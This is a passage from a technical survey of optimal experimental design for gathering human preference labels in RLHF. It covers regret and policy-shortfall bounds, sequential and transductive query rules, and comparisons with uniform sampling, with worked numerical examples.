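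Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For d ≥ 16 and n ≥ d², and for any way of choosing the pairs, there are responses and weights for which the regret is at least

d e⁻⁵/(4√n).

In the construction behind this bound, each of the d weights has size √(d/n) and an unknown sign, and the responses fill a cube around the origin. The weight vector has length d/√n, so it lies within the unit ball exactly when n ≥ d². With weights this small, n labels are too few to determine all the signs. A method gets a sign wrong with probability at least e⁻⁵/4, about 0.2%, averaged over the features and the possible sign patterns. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by at least 1/√n, and these losses add up over the d features.

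The two bounds agree on the rate d/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, but their constants differ by a factor of about 18,000. With 100 features and 20,000 labels, the upper bound is 56 and the lower bound is 0.001. Under the length limits, the regret cannot exceed 2 even if the model always picks the worst response, so the upper bound is uninformative here. It drops below 2 only at about 33 million labels. The theorem is evidence about how the number of labels should grow with the number of features, but a developer cannot use it to decide how many to buy.

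The condition n ≥ d² is also hard to meet when there are many features. 20,000 labels allow at most 141 features, and 4,096 features would require 16.8 million labels.

The lower bound uses a deliberately difficult pool, the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube, while a real prompt comes with a few dozen responses at most. For a pool that small, the pair-by-pair argument above gives an error of order √(d log(L/δ)/n), which can be well below d/√n. This is consistent with the lower bound because log L is of order d for the cube.

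### Prompts that arrive one at a time

A fixed design requires knowing the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues also consider prompts that arrive one by one, where annotators judge one pair per prompt before the next prompt arrives. They prove that if an adversary picks the prompts, no rule for choosing pairs can guarantee that the regret shrinks to zero, however many labels the annotators provide.

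Their counterexample needs only two features. The true weights θ are either (0, 1) or (0, −1). The first n − 1 prompts each offer the responses (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have equal rewards under both possibilities, so their labels carry no information about θ. The last prompt offers (0, 1) and (0, −1), and annotators judge this pair once. The better response wins 88% of the time, so a learner that follows the label chooses the worse response 12% of the time, with a regret of 2. Its expected regret is therefore 0.24 for every n.

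A designer who could see the full pool would notice the rare direction and give it half the labels. The failure also depends on the adversary, because if prompts were drawn independently from one distribution, a direction that mattered would keep appearing. It also depends on defining regret as the maximum loss over prompts. If regret were the average over all n prompts, it would be 0.24/n in this example.

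### From pairs to ranked lists

Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to this case, using the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. In that model, the annotator picks a response to rank first with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

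A list of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Let Zᵢ be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences of the pairs in list i, and let wᵢ be the share of the labels that list i receives. The design covariance becomes V = Σ wᵢZᵢZᵢᵀ, and the prediction variance of list i is tr(ZᵢᵀV⁻¹Zᵢ), the sum of the variances of its pairs. The theorem still holds, so the design that maximises the determinant of V also minimises the largest list variance, the minimum is d, and d(d + 1)/2 lists are enough. The same proof works because the derivative of the log-determinant with respect to wᵢ is the variance of list i, and the average list variance over the design is still d.

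The restriction to lists can be a disadvantage because an annotator ranks all the responses shown, so the designer cannot keep a list's informative pairs and discard its near-duplicates.

The resulting algorithm, Dope (for "D-optimal preference elicitation"), draws lists according to the design, fits θ and sorts each list by fitted reward. For the list with the largest error, the squared errors on its pairs sum to at most a constant times

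K⁶(d² + d log(1/δ))/n.

When annotators give each response a noisy numerical score instead of ranking the responses, a similar bound on the errors in the rewards holds without the K⁶. K⁶ is 64 for pairs and 15,625 for lists of five. Taken literally, then, the theorem requires about 244 times as many rankings of five responses as comparisons of two, even though a ranking of five orders ten pairs. This is almost certainly a weakness of the proof. A factor of K⁴ comes from Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error in θ, and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* acknowledges that this bound may not be tight in K.

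A second set of bounds counts pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order. With numerical scores, the probability of misordering two responses whose true rewards differ by Δ is at most

2 exp(−Δ²n/(8d)).

With 36 features and a gap of 1, this bound is 6% after 1,000 lists. With a gap of 0.5, it takes 4,000 lists to reach 6%. In the bound for rankings, the exponent has K⁴ in its denominator and an extra d added to it, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing until n is of order K⁴d²/Δ².

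*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* gives no lower bound to match these results and acknowledges that its designs may not be optimal for ranking. The D-optimal design equalises prediction variance across the lists it uses, regardless of the size of the gaps, but sorting correctly requires precision mainly where the gaps are small. Zhao and Jun raise a similar objection to both the D- and G-criteria.

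### Transductive designs

The guarantees above treat every pair in the pool as equally important, including pairs on which nobody will use the reward model. They also do not prioritize pairs that matter but that annotators cannot see. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019) defines a problem in which a learner measures one set of options to find the best option in another.

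The corresponding fixed design minimises

max aᵀV⁻¹a over all targets a,

where V is still an average over the pairs that annotators can judge. The target set replaces the pool in the maximum, and the error split works as before with a in place of z. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem no longer fixes the answer at d. The minimum may be far below d if the targets involve only a few directions, or above it if the targets are longer than the feature differences available for labelling.

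Suppose a hospital wants a reward model for answers to patients' questions but cannot show those questions to outside annotators. It instead uses public prompts to build a pool of answer pairs, each differing by 1 in exactly one of ten features. The candidate answers to patients' questions differ by 1 in both accuracy and tone and agree on the other eight features, so no pair in the pool matches them.

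The D-optimal design for the pool gives each feature a tenth of the labels. Each weight then has variance 10, and the variance of the target is 10 + 10 = 20. The transductive design gives half the labels to accuracy pairs and half to tone pairs, which reduces the target variance to 2 + 2 = 4, so the hospital needs only a fifth as many labels for the same precision. However, these labels give no information about the other eight weights, so the reward model would be useless on questions where the answers differed in, say, length.

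A transductive design can help only if the available pairs measure the target direction at all. In the two-feature counterexample above, the pairs from the first n − 1 prompts do not measure it, since no combination of them points towards (0, 1).

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* proves a lower bound on the number of measurements that any method needs, and gives an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the instance, so unlike the worst-case result for the cube, it is smaller for easy problems. Because the algorithm is sequential, it can concentrate on targets that could still be the best, whereas a fixed design must cover every target.

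### Weighting errors by the trained policy

In RLHF, the reward model matters through the policy that training produces, so a natural target set is the pairs of responses that this policy might generate. Han and colleagues derive a criterion of this kind from the training objective. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The best policy π* multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Han and colleagues show that any other policy falls short of it by exactly

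J(π*) − J(π) = β × KL(π ‖ π*),

averaged over prompts.

With a linear reward, a policy trained on θ̂ instead of θ is a small perturbation of π*. Expanding the divergence to second order gives a shortfall of about

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ)/(2β).

Here I is the policy's Fisher information, which in the linear case is the covariance of the features φ(x, y) over responses y drawn from π*, averaged over prompts x. Taking the expectation over the labels turns the quadratic form into tr(I Cov(θ̂))/(2β). Cov(θ̂) is about H⁻¹/n, which is within constant factors of V⁻¹/n if no label is too predictable.

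The design should therefore minimise tr(IΣ⁺), where Σ is Han and colleagues' design covariance and Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse. In the linear model Σ is β²V, so minimising tr(IV⁺) gives the same design. The pseudoinverse inverts V in the directions that comparisons can measure and is zero in the others, so prompt-only features no longer cause a problem.

The covariance of φ is half the average of zzᵀ over two independent draws from the policy, so the criterion tr(IV⁺) is half the average prediction variance over pairs of responses that the policy would generate. It weights each pair by how often the trained model would have to choose between its two responses, whereas the G-criterion depends only on the pair in the pool with the largest variance, however rare that pair is.

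For a policy trained with DPO, Han and colleagues prove that with enough labels, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

C(δ) tr(IΣ⁺)/n.

They also prove that no method of training on the same labels can have an average shortfall below

β tr(IΣ⁺)/(2n),

where the average runs over a prior on the true parameters as well as over the labels, and the trace is likewise averaged over the prior.

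The paper describes the bounds as matching, and both contain the same trace and the same 1/n. However, the constant in the upper bound grows with the number of measurable features and with 1/δ, which together contribute a factor of 2,000 for 100 features and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The feature count enters because the proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix by its trace. The normal approximation for θ̂ has no such factor, so the trace is probably the right measure and the proof is probably loose. Neither bound gives much information about the actual shortfall, but both support using the trace to compare designs.

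The shortfall falls like 1/n, whereas the regret bound of Scheid and colleagues falls like 1/√n, because errors affect the two policies differently. A small error can make a policy that always picks the top-scoring response switch to a worse one, and the policy's worst-case loss is proportional to the error. A KL-penalised policy changes its probabilities smoothly around an optimum, so its loss is proportional to the error squared.

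The theorems of Han and colleagues assume that the policy class contains π*, the features are bounded, and the scores vary smoothly with the parameters. They also assume that the design covers every measurable direction and that the DPO loss has a single minimiser in the limit of unlimited data. The most restrictive assumption is that each prompt's candidate responses differ from one another in every measurable direction. With twelve responses per prompt, the differences span at most 11 dimensions, so this assumption can hold for at most 11 measurable features. The proof seems to need it only to keep I invertible, and since I is an average over prompts, a weaker condition on the prompts as a whole would probably be enough.

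The criterion also shares the weakness of any design based on V when some outcomes in the pool are nearly certain.

### Using the starting model in place of the trained one

The matrix I depends on π*, which nobody has before training. Han and colleagues propose a plug-in design that uses the starting model's parameters instead. They prove that if these parameters are within a certain distance of the optimal ones, the plug-in design's trace is at most a constant times the smallest possible trace. The constant approaches 1 as the distance shrinks to zero. In the linear model, V does not depend on the parameters, so the plug-in design only replaces I. A developer can estimate the replacement by sampling responses from the starting model and computing the covariance of their features.

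The quality of this substitute depends on how far training moves the policy. In the linear model, the optimal policy's weights differ from the starting weights by θ/β, so a weak penalty (small β) makes the difference large.

The earlier 90:10 pool shows the effect. Here each pair comes from its own prompt, and the common prompts test the first feature while the rare ones test the second. The starting model picks each response half the time. The first weight is 0.46 and the second is zero, so every label is close to a coin toss and V is sufficient. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy picks the better response to the common prompts 99% of the time. The table gives tr(IV⁻¹) for four designs, first with I computed from the starting model and then from the optimal policy.

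| Design (first feature : second feature) | Trace with the starting model's I | Trace with the optimal policy's I |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, 90:10 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Plug-in design, 75:25 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Even split (D-optimal), 50:50 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Best for the optimal policy, 37:63 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The plug-in design needs about 75% more labels than the best design for the policy that training should produce, and 65% more than the even split, even though it looks best when judged from the starting model. Once the policy is nearly certain on the common prompts, a small error in the first weight barely changes its behaviour, and most of the remaining loss comes from error in the second weight. The plug-in design still does much better than the random draw.

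With β = 1, the optimal policy stays close to the starting model and picks the better response to the common prompts only 61% of the time. The best split is then within one percentage point of the plug-in design's 75:25 split.

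## Error guarantees for designs that adapt to labels

A sequential method chooses queries using an estimate of θ that improves as labels arrive, rather than relying on V or on a guess at θ. This makes informative pairs easier to find, but early labels also influence which pairs are chosen later, and the sharpest error bounds do not cover this case.

### The sequential D-optimal rule

Liu and colleagues begin with a small set of labelled pairs, spread over different kinds of prompt so that they cover the feature space. They then repeat three steps until the budget runs out:

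1. Fit θ̂ to all the labels so far.
2. For every pair in the pool, compute the predicted win probability p = σ(zᵀθ̂) and the label variance p(1 − p).
3. Query the pair whose label would most increase the determinant of the information matrix.

The third step seems to need a new determinant for every pair in the pool. The matrix determinant lemma avoids this. For any invertible matrix A and vector u,

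det(A + uuᵀ) = det(A) × (1 + uᵀA⁻¹u).

To see why, take out the factor A, which leaves det(I + A⁻¹uuᵀ). The matrix A⁻¹uuᵀ has rank one, and its only non-zero eigenvalue is uᵀA⁻¹u. Now let A = nH, the total information from n labels, and let u = √(p(1 − p)) z. A label on the pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z / n.

Since n is the same for every pair, the rule queries the pair with the highest score p(1 − p)·zᵀH⁻¹z. A pair scores low if its outcome is almost certain or if earlier labels already cover its direction. The score also appears in the proof of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem when the theorem is applied to H. Moving a small share of the labels to a pair changes the log-determinant of H at a rate equal to that pair's score minus d, so the rule always takes the steepest available step towards the D-optimal design.

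This example has two features and three pairs. Annotators have judged the pair z = (1, 0) six times, and each response won three times. They have judged (0, 1) eight times, and the first response won six. Nobody has judged (0, 3). The fitted weights are 0 and 1.10, and the total information on each feature is 1.5. The table shows how much one more label on each pair would raise the determinant, both now and after the first query.

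| Pair | Predicted p at the start | Gain, first step | Gain, second step, if the favourite won | Gain, second step, if the favourite lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| (0, 3) | 0.96 | 21% | 15% | 52% |

The rule first queries (0, 3) because its length makes up for its predictable outcome. Under the model, the favoured response has a 96% chance of winning. If it wins, the second weight rises to 1.16 and the rule queries (1, 0) next. If it loses, the second weight drops to 0.12, which makes the predicted outcome of (0, 3) nearly even, and the rule repeats the query.

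### Choosing the annotator as well

Liu and colleagues also choose which annotator to ask. They give each annotator a rationality β, which can vary by subject, and assume that the annotator prefers the first response with probability σ(βzᵀθ). The score becomes β²p(1 − p)·zᵀH⁻¹z. They prove that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative.

When two responses have a reward gap of 3, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better one 99.8% of the time. An annotator with β = 1 picks it 95% of the time but provides 4.6 times as much information, because the occasional mistakes show how large the gap is. With a gap of 0.5, the more rational annotator (β = 2) provides 3.3 times as much information as the other.

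Liu and colleagues conclude that a developer should not ask only lawyers to judge answers to legal questions. That advice depends heavily on the model's assumption that less expert annotators' mistakes follow the logistic curve. If an annotator errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, their mistakes carry no information about the size of the reward gap. The advice also requires knowing β, which the theory treats as known but a developer would have to estimate from past labels.

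### What the guarantees cover

APO, the method in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), uses a slightly different rule. It queries the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, leaving out the candidate's own p(1 − p). In the example above, zᵀH⁻¹z is 0.67n for the first two pairs and 6n for (0, 3). If the estimate stayed at 1.10, APO would query (0, 3) about 39 times before querying (1, 0).

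This persistence suits the error that Das and colleagues want to control, which is the same worst-case regret over prompts that Scheid and colleagues bound. Their bound, ignoring logarithms and the size of θ, is

d/√(κn),

where κ is the smallest p(1 − p) that any allowed value of θ could produce for any pair. (They write κ for the inverse of this number.)

The proof reuses the determinant lemma. As in the fixed-design proofs, the regret on a prompt is at most a parameter error, here of order √d, times the square root of the prediction variance for the pair formed by the best response and the chosen one. APO always queries the pair with the largest variance, so this variance is at most that of the queried pair. Replacing H by κV multiplies the bound by 1/√κ. Each query multiplies the determinant of the total matrix by one plus the queried pair's variance. Because this matrix is d × d, its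 determinant grows no faster than about nᵈ, so the variances of all n queries add up to at most about d log n, and their average is at most about d log n / n.

Das and colleagues point out that the argument also works with V in place of H, and their practical version uses V. But with a fixed pool, choices based on V do not depend on the labels, so the theorem gives no evidence that adapting to labels helps. Its bound has the same d/√n rate as Scheid and colleagues' bound for fixed designs. Its milder dependence on κ, 1/√κ instead of 1/κ, comes from a sharper analysis of the logistic function.

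In the 2025 version of the paper, Das and colleagues add a lower bound on regret of order d/√n for every method, adaptive or not. The proof uses the same cube construction as Scheid and colleagues' lower bound, but shows that any method gets at least 15% of the signs wrong on average, compared with 0.2% in the earlier proof. With 100 features and 20,000 labels, this means a regret of at least about 0.11, ninety times what the earlier proof gives.

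The construction also shows why worst-case rates cannot reveal a benefit from adapting. Its weights are so small that the two outcomes of every comparison are almost equally likely, so H is almost exactly V/4 and knowing θ would not change the design.

Liu and colleagues prove two results about their rule. One is that the error in θ̂ becomes normal as n grows, with the covariance that the D-optimal design for the true θ would give. This result depends on the labels, since V alone would not lead to that design. However, it holds only in the limit, and it requires annotators to judge the best pairs many times.

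Their second result concerns a pessimistic policy, which maximises the lowest average reward consistent with the confidence region. Its regret, averaged over prompts, is at most of order

√(d/n) × √(vᵀH⁻¹v),

where v is the average feature vector of the best responses. This looks better than d/√n, but under a D-optimal design zᵀH⁻¹z can be as large as d/κ for a pair in the pool. If v is as hard to measure as such a pair, the bound is again d/√(κn). The theorem's constants are unspecified and may depend on κ too. The bound also uses v itself instead of a difference, so adding the same vector to every response's features changes the bound without changing any comparison.

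*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies a harder problem in which the learner must run policies to obtain the behaviour that annotators compare. Its algorithm draws reward weights at random around the current estimate, trains a policy on them, and collects unlabelled pairs until the determinant of the total design covariance has grown by a set factor. It then chooses which pairs to label. With ten features, 10,000 rounds, a growth factor of 2 and all scale constants near 1, the algorithm uses at most about 100 batches.

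Within a batch, the method repeatedly adds the pair that most increases the matrix's determinant. It can choose the same pair more than once, and it stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would give. Suppose the matrix starts as the identity, and the batch has nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). Labelling every pair once gives a determinant of 10 × 2 = 20. Labelling the common pair four times and the rare one three times also gives 5 × 4 = 20, with seven labels instead of ten.

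The regret bound does not reflect this saving, because it matches the bound without any design up to a constant. The paper notes that, in the worst case, total regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of rounds only if the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Work | Error measured | Rate, ignoring logarithms | Dependence on the smallest p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
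| Das and colleagues | Largest regret over prompts | d/√n | 1/√κ |
| Liu and colleagues | Average regret over prompts, pessimistic policy | √(d/n) times a coverage term | Inside the coverage term and possibly the constants |
| *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Total regret over n rounds | √(d³n) | 1/√κ |

Dividing the last rate by n gives √(d³/n) per round. The extra factor of √d comes from random exploration, which keeps the method computable when the learner cannot list all policies.

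### Why adaptive choice complicates the statistics

Choosing queries based on earlier labels can bias an estimate even when each label is unbiased. Suppose responses A and B are equally likely to win a comparison, and an experimenter asks for a second label only if A loses the first. A's recorded win rate is then 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and zero a quarter of the time. It averages 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

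The proof by Jun and colleagues shows where the same problem arises in logistic regression. The error on a pair is approximately a weighted sum of the random errors in the labels, with weights that depend on H. If the experimenter fixes the pairs in advance, the weights are constants and the label errors are independent, so the sum stays small. If early labels help decide which pairs come later, H depends on those labels, so the weights are no longer independent of the errors they multiply.

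For a fixed design, the error on one pair is at most

3.5 √(log(2(2 + m)/δ)) × √(zᵀH⁻¹z/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of distinct pairs labelled. The last factor is the usual standard error. With 5,000 distinct pairs and 95% confidence, the bound is about 12 standard errors, against 2 for a textbook interval.

*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* gives the wider bound for adaptive choice that Jun and colleagues use for comparison. This bound covers every direction at once, so it replaces the logarithm with d plus a logarithm. With 100 features and 20,000 labels, the interval is about three times wider, ignoring constants and a factor for the size of θ.

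The fixed-design bound, too, holds only if the squared standard error of every labelled pair is at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + m)/δ)), which is 1/113 in this example. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, any design has a labelled pair with zᵀH⁻¹z of at least 4d, so the condition requires at least 45,000 labels, and a developer with 20,000 could not use the theorem.

Pairs with predictable labels raise this requirement further, but they need not slow learning once it is met. In an example adapted from Jun and colleagues, two responses have rewards r and r − ε. Finding the better one takes about eʳ/ε² labels if annotators can compare each only with a third response of reward zero, but about 1/ε² if they can compare the two directly. For r = 5 and ε = 0.1, the indirect comparisons take 143 times as many labels.

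The example suggests that the factor 1/√κ in Das and colleagues' regret bound can be avoided for large budgets, although they believe it cannot. Once the fitted reward is fairly accurate, it can misrank only responses with similar rewards, and annotators can compare those directly, with p close to one half. Predictable pairs should then increase the number of labels needed at the start without changing the later rate. The sample bound for Jun and colleagues' own algorithm, which looks for the single best option, has this form, with 1/κ in a separate start-up term. They also construct logistic problems in which some start-up term of this kind is unavoidable and grows exponentially with the number of features.

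### Ordering every pair correctly

Zhao and Jun want a reward model that, with probability at least 1 − δ, identifies the better response in every pair in the pool. An error in the size of a reward gap matters to them only if it changes the gap's sign.

The fitted sign is right whenever the error is smaller than the true gap, |zᵀθ|. Since the error is about √(zᵀH⁻¹z/n) times a constant and a logarithm, the number of labels a pair requires is proportional to

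zᵀH⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)².

The pair with the largest ratio determines the budget, so the best design minimises the largest ratio in the pool. Zhao and Jun call this minimum ρ*. Minimising the largest numerator alone would give a G-optimal design for H. Because of the denominator, a pair with a gap of 0.1 must have a prediction variance 100 times smaller than that of a pair with a gap of 1.

The design depends on θ, so their algorithm works in rounds. After a warm-up, it uses each round's previous estimate to compute a design, collects labels, and fits θ̂ to that round's labels alone. It then drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold and halves the threshold. The algorithm chooses all of a round's pairs before collecting any of that round's labels, so Jun and colleagues' bound applies to each fit.

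The bound does not apply to a single fit to the labels from all rounds, so the algorithm ends by sending every pair from the main rounds back to annotators, as many times as before, and fits the final reward model only to the new labels. This doubles the number of labels those rounds require. A developer who only wanted the winner of each pair in the pool could skip this step, because each round's fit already picks the winners of the pairs dropped in that round. The new labels are necessary for a single θ̂ that picks the winner of every pair.

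Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule. It computes a confidence interval for each reward gap and queries the pair with the largest value of

confidence width − |estimated gap|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The difference is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. In the following example, three rules pick three different pairs.

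| Estimated gap | Width | Interval | Width minus gap | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 | Largest prediction variance |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | Uncertainty sampling |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 to 1.8 | 0.6 | Greedy rule |

To show the benefit, Zhao and Jun analyse a pool of d pairs in which the two items in pair i differ only in feature i, by 1. All the weights equal 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The pairs share no features, so each needs its own labels, in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p) × gap²). APO's rule keeps all the confidence widths about equal, so it continues to query the clear pairs until there are enough labels to decide the last pair, which is nearly tied. This takes about d/ε² labels in total. The greedy rule stops querying a pair once its confidence interval excludes zero, and needs about d + 1/ε² labels.

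With 100 features, ε = 0.1, 95% confidence and the constants from their proof, the numbers are as follows.

| Labels | Equal confidence widths | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| On each of the 99 clear pairs | 97,000 | 970 |
| On the near-tie | 77,000 | 77,000 |
| Total | 9.7 million | 173,000 |

The greedy rule needs 56 times fewer labels, but its confidence widths are not proven valid in general. They come from the fixed-design bound, while the rule chooses pairs adaptively and never relabels them. In this example, labels on one pair affect only that pair's estimate, so a bound that holds for every possible number of labels would fix the problem and add only a logarithmic factor.

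### How close the design comes to the minimum

Any method that orders the pool correctly must distinguish θ from every set of weights that would reverse at least one pair. Zhao and Jun find a small change in the weights that reverses the pair with the largest ratio, and calculate how much the labels can reveal about that change. If no true reward gap exceeds B, the expected number of labels is at least

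8κ_B ρ* × log(1/(2.4δ)),

where κ_B = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) is the label variance at the largest gap.

The main term in the upper bound is also proportional to ρ*, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithms, a constant and the factor 1/(8κ_B). This factor is about 0.6 for B = 1, 19 for B = 5 and 2,750 for B = 10. In the 100-feature example, ρ* is 905 and the lower bound is about 3,000 labels.

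The upper bound has other terms that can be far larger than ρ*. One of them, ρ₀, ensures that Jun and colleagues' condition holds in every round. It is about 18 million in the same example, in the same units as ρ*, and ρ* would exceed it only if the gap ε were below about 0.0005. The warm-up formula also requires at least 6.5 million labels for 100 pairs, 15 features and gaps of at most 1, whereas the version Zhao and Jun run in simulations uses 75. The theory therefore supports dividing by the squared gap as a criterion for a design, but it does not explain why the algorithm would do well with a realistic number of labels.

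Zhao and Jun describe their guarantee as the first instance-dependent one for this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* also gives instance-dependent bounds, with regret of order d²/Δ after about d²/Δ² queries, where Δ is the sub-optimality gap over all prompts. Those bounds concern regret rather than the order of every pair, and they use a single gap for the whole problem, whereas ρ* depends on each pair's gap.

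### When the order of a near-tie matters

Zhao and Jun object to regret as a measure because it depends only on the response the policy picks. A reward model that ranks the best of three responses first but swaps the other two has zero regret. The criticism is fair when training also uses the lower-ranked responses, as reinforcement learning does whenever the language model generates them. Ordering every pair correctly is also the natural goal when the ranking itself is the end product, as in a league table.

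For a large pool, though, the goal is unachievable. If 660,000 pairs have reward gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest gap is about 0.0000015, so 1/ε² is more than 400 billion.

In most uses of a reward model, ordering a near-tie wrongly also does little harm. If a developer measures accuracy against human labels, reversing a pair with a gap of 0.1 lowers the expected agreement on that pair from 52.5% to 47.5%, while reversing a pair with a gap of 3 lowers it from 95% to 5%. In the 100-feature example, the greedy rule uses 44% of its labels to settle near-ties.

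For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap matters as well as its sign. Suppose the starting model picks two responses to a prompt equally often, and the penalty weight β is 1. If the true gap is 0.1 and the fitted gap is −0.1, the order is wrong and the policy falls short of the best one by 0.005. If the true gap is 1 and the fitted gap is 3, the order is right but the shortfall is 0.17, 34 times as large. Han and colleagues' criterion fits this use better because it weights squared reward errors by how often the policy faces each choice.

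Regret is the appropriate measure when a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Confusing two responses then reduces the reward by at most the gap between them, while the number of labels needed to separate them grows as one over the gap squared. A developer who can accept a loss of η on any pair could replace the gap in Zhao and Jun's ratio with the larger of the gap and η. In Zhao and Jun's example with 100 features and ε = 0.01, the exact goal gives a ρ* of about 40,500. A tolerance of η = 0.5 reduces ρ* to 520, almost all of which comes from the 99 clear pairs.

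## How much the bounds improve on uniform sampling

Most of the theorems above bound the error of one design and give no matching figure for uniform sampling, but the two are easy to compare. In the Cauchy–Schwarz split, the bound on the parameter error is the same for every fixed set of pairs, so it cancels when one design's error bound is divided by another's. The ratio of the error bounds is therefore the square root of the ratio of the designs' prediction variances, zᵀV⁻¹z/n. Unless a reward gap is given, the calculations below assume that every label is close to a coin toss, so that H is V/4.

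### The largest possible gain

Uniform sampling gives each of the L pairs in the pool a share of 1/L, so V = A/L, where A is the sum of zzᵀ over the pool. A pair's prediction variance is then L/n times its leverage,

h = zᵀA⁻¹z.

Leverage never exceeds 1. Let u = A⁻¹z. Then uᵀAu is the sum of (uᵀz′)² over all pairs z′ in the pool, and (uᵀz)² is one of the terms, so uᵀAu ≥ (uᵀz)². The left side equals h and the right side equals h², so h ≥ h² and hence h ≤ 1.

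The largest prediction variance under uniform sampling is therefore at most L/n, while under the G-optimal design it is d/n. The first is at most L/d times the second, so the error bound for uniform sampling is at most √(L/d) times the bound for the G-optimal design.

A pair has a leverage of 1 when no other pair in the pool measures its direction. Suppose 999 pairs have z = (1, 0) and the last has z = (0, 1). Uniform sampling gives the last pair a thousandth of the labels, so its variance is 1,000/n. The G-optimal design gives it half the labels, and every pair then has a variance of 2/n. The design therefore reduces the last pair's variance by a factor of 500 and its error by a factor of about 22. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* uses a pool of the same shape to show that uniform sampling cannot match the design's guarantee in general. In that pool, the squared error is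 of order dL/n with uniform sampling and d²/n with the design.

If 500 pairs have z = (1, 0) and 500 have z = (0, 1), uniform sampling is the G-optimal design and the ratio is 1. The same is true for any number of orthogonal directions if each has the same number of pairs and all feature differences have the same length.

For a pool of 660,000 pairs and 100 features, the variance ratio is at most 6,600 and the error ratio at most 81. Reaching these limits would require a pair whose direction no other pair in the pool measures at all.

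### The average over the pool

The proof of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem used the fact that a design's prediction variance, averaged over its own labels, is always d/n. Uniform sampling labels pairs in the same proportions as the pool, so its average variance over the pool is exactly d/n for any pool. Under the G-optimal design, no pair's variance exceeds d/n, so the average over the pool is at most d/n and can equal it.

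It does so in the 999:1 pool, where the even split doubles the variance of the common pairs from about 1/n to 2/n, cancelling the large improvement on the odd pair.

A design can also target the average directly. If the odd pair gets a share w of the labels, the average variance times n is

0.999/(1 − w) + 0.001/w,

which is smallest when the two shares are proportional to √0.999 and √0.001. The minimum is about 1.06, at w = 3.1%.

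| Design | Share for the odd pair | Largest variance × n | Average variance × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 |
| G-optimal | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Half the labels from each of these two | 25% | 4 | 1.34 |
| Best for the average | 3.1% | 33 | 1.06 |

The mixture in the third row has a lower average than either of the designs it combines. In any pool, an equal mixture gives each pair at most twice the variance it would have under the better design for that pair, because half the labels still come from that design. This makes mixing a low-risk choice for a developer who doesn't know which error will matter.

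The average variance can improve by much more than a factor of two when there are many rare directions. In *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015) study a pool of unit vectors along d orthogonal axes. Each axis except the first has a share 1/d² of the pool, and the first has the rest. With 100 features, 99% of the pool lies along the first axis, and uniform sampling has an average variance of 100/n. A design that gives half its labels to the common axis and spreads the other half over the 99 rare ones has an average of about 4/n, so it needs about 25 times fewer labels to reach the same average. The G-optimal design gives each axis 1% of the labels and has an average of 100/n, the same as uniform sampling, so the saving in this pool comes entirely from choosing a criterion that matches the error, which here is the average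 variance.

They also show that, for logistic regression with a large enough budget, the expected excess log-loss on the pool is proportional to tr(H⁻¹H₀)/n. Excess log-loss measures how far the predicted win probabilities are from the true ones, H is the Fisher information of the labelled pairs, and H₀ is that of the whole pool. Han and colleagues obtained the same kind of trace with the trained policy's responses in place of the pool.

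Since H depends on θ, Chaudhuri and colleagues first label a small random sample and fit a rough estimate θ̂. They then compute the design for θ̂ and collect the remaining labels in a single second round. In that round, they draw a fraction n^(−1/6) of the labels by uniform sampling, which is 19% for 20,000 labels, and the rest from the computed design.

### Why held-out accuracy may not move

Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs drawn from the same source as the pool and report the fraction it orders correctly. In the 999:1 pool, the odd pair makes up one thousandth of such a test.

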